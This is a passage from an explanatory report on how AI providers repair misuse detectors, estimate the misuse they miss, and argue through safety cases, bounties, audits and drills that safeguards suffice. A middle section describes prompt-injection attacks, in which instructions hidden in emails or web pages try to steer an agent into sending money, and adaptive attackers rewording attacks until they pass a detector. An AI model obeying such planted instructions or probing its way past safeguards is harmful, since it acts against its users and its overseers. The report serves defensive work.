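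Honest mistakes are a more common danger. Each patch catches the last evasion but also flags some harmless text, and these false positives accumulate. In *Penumbra* (2026), which tested automated checks of whether AI outputs meet legal obligations, repeated patching raised recall by 3.4 percentage points and the false positive rate from 2.6% to 18.2%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the same changes would catch about three more harmful conversations and flag about 15,600 more harmless ones.

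The provider should therefore test every repair on the harmless users whose requests most resemble the evasion. In the technician's case, these are security staff who do have permission. The provider also needs a test set that the loop never uses for training, and a quick way to undo a bad change. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a loop with both. Each update makes one small change, and if it doesn't help, the system restores the previous version exactly.

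More examples can't fix every evasion. Sometimes the provider has to redesign the detector, as Anthropic did when it switched to an exchange classifier.

Searching old logs can show who else used the evasion and how long it worked. It makes more sense to start with exchanges that closely resemble the known evasion and with accounts that already have flags than to run the repaired detector on everything. At a billion exchanges a day and a false positive rate of 0.05%, running it on 30 days of logs would produce about 15 million false alarms. If the provider keeps logs for only 30 days, it can't tell whether the evasion worked before that.

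### Does training on simple paraphrases help against stronger attacks?

A provider can also try to prepare for rewording before it happens. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested this on a related problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make an AI agent do something its user doesn't want, such as sending money. The paper's detector scores each sentence using the user's request and the surrounding text, and removes the suspicious ones.

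They had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences in seven styles, without checking whether the paraphrases fooled the detector, and gave the paraphrases a small share of the training weight. Then they tested the detector against a stronger attacker, a model that rewrote each instruction over six rounds and received feedback each time on whether it had worked. The table covers two sets of office and everyday tasks, the second more complex. "Tasks done" is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

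| Weight of paraphrases in training | Simpler set: tasks done | Simpler set: attacks that succeeded | Complex set: tasks done | Complex set: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| None | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 41.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The paraphrases made the detector more robust, even though they were much simpler than the attacks it later faced. On the simpler tasks, a weight of 1% halved successful attacks and lowered usefulness by about seven percentage points. On the complex tasks, usefulness fell much more, and at a weight of 5% the agent could do almost nothing. Some of the drop at 1% may be chance or a side effect of the extra training, because a weight of only 0.1% lowered the share of tasks completed to 27.8% without reducing attacks. The best setting also varied by type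 of task. Banking tasks became much safer with almost no loss of usefulness, while tasks on the software site GitHub lost a lot of usefulness for little gain in safety.

It is unclear how well this would work against misuse by the user. An instruction hidden in an email often looks out of place, and the detector can compare it with what the user asked for. The technician's request comes from the user, so the detector has no separate user request to compare it with.

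### What a block message teaches

Liu and colleagues' results also show how much feedback helps an attacker. On the simpler tasks, a competing detector called PIGuard stopped every attack that used a fixed wording, but 26.7% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. With no detector, the adaptive attacks succeeded slightly less often than the fixed ones, so they weren't stronger in general. The attacker got past PIGuard using only feedback on whether each attempt had worked.

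Even a bare refusal helps an adversary, and the provider can't avoid this unless it answers the question or pretends to. Pretending is unfair to honest users. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a deliberately vague answer may not realize something is missing, and a false answer could hurt a patient. A provider that silently steers its model should therefore only have it omit information, and only where the danger is severe.

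| What the user is told | Value to an honest user | Value to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the answer is weaker | None, and it may mislead them | Very little |
| The model can't help | They know to look elsewhere | This wording failed |
| The rule, the general subject and how to appeal or get verified access | They can correct a misunderstanding | Slightly more than a bare refusal |
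| The phrase, score or safeguard that caused the block | They can reword at once | Which part to change next |

The third option, which resembles the ban notice suggested earlier, seems best for most blocks. An honest user who gets no explanation will probably reword the question several times, which makes them look like an adversary. Secrecy also has limited benefit. In the earlier example, learning from each failure cut the number of attempts needed from 100 to 36, so hiding every hint would at most triple an adversary's work. Fast bans can increase it much more.

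The wording of a block message and the time it takes to appear should not reveal which safeguard caused the block. A person handling an appeal can explain more, because an adversary can't go through that process hundreds of times a day.

### Estimating what the detectors missed

The repair loop fixes only the evasions that somebody finds. To learn how many remain, the provider has to examine traffic that no detector flagged.

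If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and find no harm, the true rate of harm in unflagged exchanges could still be about 1 in 10,000. At a billion exchanges a day, that is 100,000 harmful exchanges. If a share p of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/30,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When a sample of n contains no cases, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) uses the rule in a study of mental health conversations with an AI, where a random sample of 600 gives a limit of 0.5%.

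Small samples can reveal that a detector is bad, but they can't show that it is good enough for rare and serious misuse. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a check of 29 unflagged messages found four missed cases. In the earlier review queue example, the detector missed 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, or one in a million. To rule out a higher rate, reviewers would have to read 3 million exchanges without finding any harm, which would take 12,500 working days at two minutes per exchange.

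A language model could do most of the reading, but its errors matter more when harm is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the social network Pinterest handles this. The rate that a labelling model measures is

measured rate = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

where θ is the true rate, r is the model's recall and f is its false positive rate. If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false alarms. With 3 million exchanges and the same f, the model would produce about 3,000 false alarms, which people could check in around 100 hours. They still wouldn't see the cases that the model missed.

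Pinterest's system also samples risky content more often, then gives each of those items less weight in the total to compensate. In three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels.

Suppose 100 of a million unflagged exchanges are harmful. Eighty of these are among the 10,000 exchanges that came closest to being flagged, and 20 are among the other 990,000. A random sample of 2,000 would contain 0.2 harmful exchanges on average, so reviewers would usually find none. If they instead read a random 1,000 from each group, they would find about eight in the first group. Since they read a tenth of that group, each of the eight represents 10 harmful exchanges, which gives an estimate of 80 for the group.

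Each find in the second group would represent 990 exchanges, but only about one sample in 50 would include such a find. When one did, the estimate would jump from 80 to over 1,000. The estimate is right on average but too low in most samples, and it misses the cases the detector rated safest. Risk-weighted sampling therefore works well for finding near misses but poorly for finding blind spots. Weighting too strongly also makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting narrowed the uncertainty by 46%, while very strong weighting made it almost three times as wide as it was under moderate weighting.

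**Comparing two detectors.** Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. A provider can do the same with two detectors. Suppose the first finds 200 confirmed cases and the second finds 150, with 100 in common. The first detector found 100 of the second's 150 cases, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all cases, the total is

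200 × 150 / 100 = 300

Together the detectors found 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different cases, so they missed about 50.

This assumes that a case missed by one detector is no harder than average for the other. In practice, both were usually trained on similar examples and have trouble with the same disguises, which makes the estimate too low, possibly by a lot. Suppose another 300 cases are in a language that neither detector can process. The counts and the estimate of 300 stay the same, but the true total is 600 and the detectors missed 350.

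The provider can reduce this problem by comparing sources that work differently, such as a classifier and reports from outsiders. People must also confirm the cases before the provider estimates the total. If 30 of the first detector's 200 cases were false alarms that the second didn't share, the correct estimate would be 255. Even with these precautions, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

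### Turning test results into an argument

A provider that has repaired its detectors and estimated how much misuse they miss still has to decide whether they are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The provider states what its safeguards must prevent and which adversaries it has in mind, lists the safeguards, and gathers evidence that they work. It then plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The list should include safeguards that maintain the others, such as a repair loop.

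These steps make it much harder to present a few good test scores as proof of safety, but they don't set a pass mark. A safety case can provide one. The term comes from engineering, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

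*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical company worried about novices causing large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the company records how long each answer takes them. Constant bans would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the company measures the effect of bans separately. It tells the red-teamers when they would have lost an account, then adds the time a second team needed to get a new one to the recorded time.

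The company then estimates how this extra time affects real attackers. The expected harm in a year is

R = a · D · Σ f(t) · p(t)

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, f(t) is the share of attackers who give up after time t, and p(t) is their chance of success by then. (The original uses an integral.) Safeguards don't change how much useful work an attack needs, only how long it takes. In this invented example, they triple the time:

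| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance of success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70 | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 25 | 5% | 1% |
| 36 weeks | 5 | 20% | 5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **2.95** | **0.5** |

With safeguards, someone who spends 12 weeks gets only as far as they would have in four without them. If 0.2 attacks a year would succeed without any AI, the model adds 2.75 a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them. The company can compare this added 0.3 attacks a year with the highest risk it is willing to accept.

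Response time affects the result too. Suppose a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless until the company fixes it. If the fix takes one month, that year's average rises from 0.3 added attacks to about 0.5, and if it takes three months, to about 0.9. This average ignores the time attackers need to exploit the jailbreak. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to pass the limit, so a company that always responds within one month would have time to act.

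### Which assumptions carry the argument?

The most important assumption is that an attack needs many answers over weeks. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough, and they leave open how to handle harm that occurs faster than a company can respond.

The argument also depends on whether attackers have to keep spending time on evasion. If they need a week to find a universal jailbreak and can then ask anything, someone with 12 weeks still has 11 weeks of useful work, and almost all the protection in the table disappears. Repairing safeguards quickly prevents this by forcing attackers to keep finding new methods. The hypothetical company in the argument updates its models every 24 hours.

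But the company can only fix problems it knows about. The month starts when it identifies the rising risk, so it may never start if a group finds a jailbreak and keeps quiet. A safety case should therefore include estimates of missed misuse.

The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers. That is plausible when the attackers are novices, whom the paper defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It is much less plausible when they are a state-backed group, and that case would need a separate argument. Experts also have to estimate, mostly without data, how many people will attempt misuse and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and suggest erring on the side of caution. The calculation is still useful because a critic can change one number and check whether the conclusion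 holds.

### Bounties, audits and drills

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a working jailbreak. It can continue after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends it to keep the risk estimate current. The reward has to compete with what an attacker would pay. The paper's hypothetical company also buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. It pays its hired red-teamers a bonus for success and gives them no shares, so that they don't profit from a smooth release. An unclaimed reward is only weak evidence that safeguards work, because outside experts broke an Anthropic system that bounty participants had failed to break.

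Outside auditors can check the parts of a company's argument that the company would like to believe. AISI recommends that third parties either gather evidence or assess the company's own, and that companies publish their justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary. An auditor who only reads documents will mostly learn whether the company followed its own procedures. It would be much better to let the auditor draw a fresh sample of unflagged traffic under strict privacy rules, choose the test cases and compare the results with the company's figures.

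Bounties and audits don't usually test reviewers and referral staff. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response to new risks before release, and a provider could extend this into a full drill. An authorised tester plays the fired technician for several days, first asking about the hospital's network, then writing about hurting a former manager, and finally returning under a second account. The reviewers don't know this is a test. Referral staff prepare a report and call a police contact who has agreed to take part, and a supervisor makes sure nobody sends officers to a real address.

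The provider should record when each step happened and whether it came in time. The harm window from Pramod and colleagues' benchmark would work well as the standard for a timely flag. Some drills should use a harmless user whose activity resembles misuse, such as a contractor with real permission to test the network, because a team that bans everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. Others should be held on a weekend or use a language that few reviewers speak.

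Testing each stage separately can make the whole chain look more reliable than it is. If detection, review, the ban and the referral each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only 66% of the time. A drill of the whole chain also reveals problems between stages, such as a reviewer who makes the right decision and an automated system that never carries it out. But drills take a lot of work, so a provider will never run many. Even 20 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 14%.
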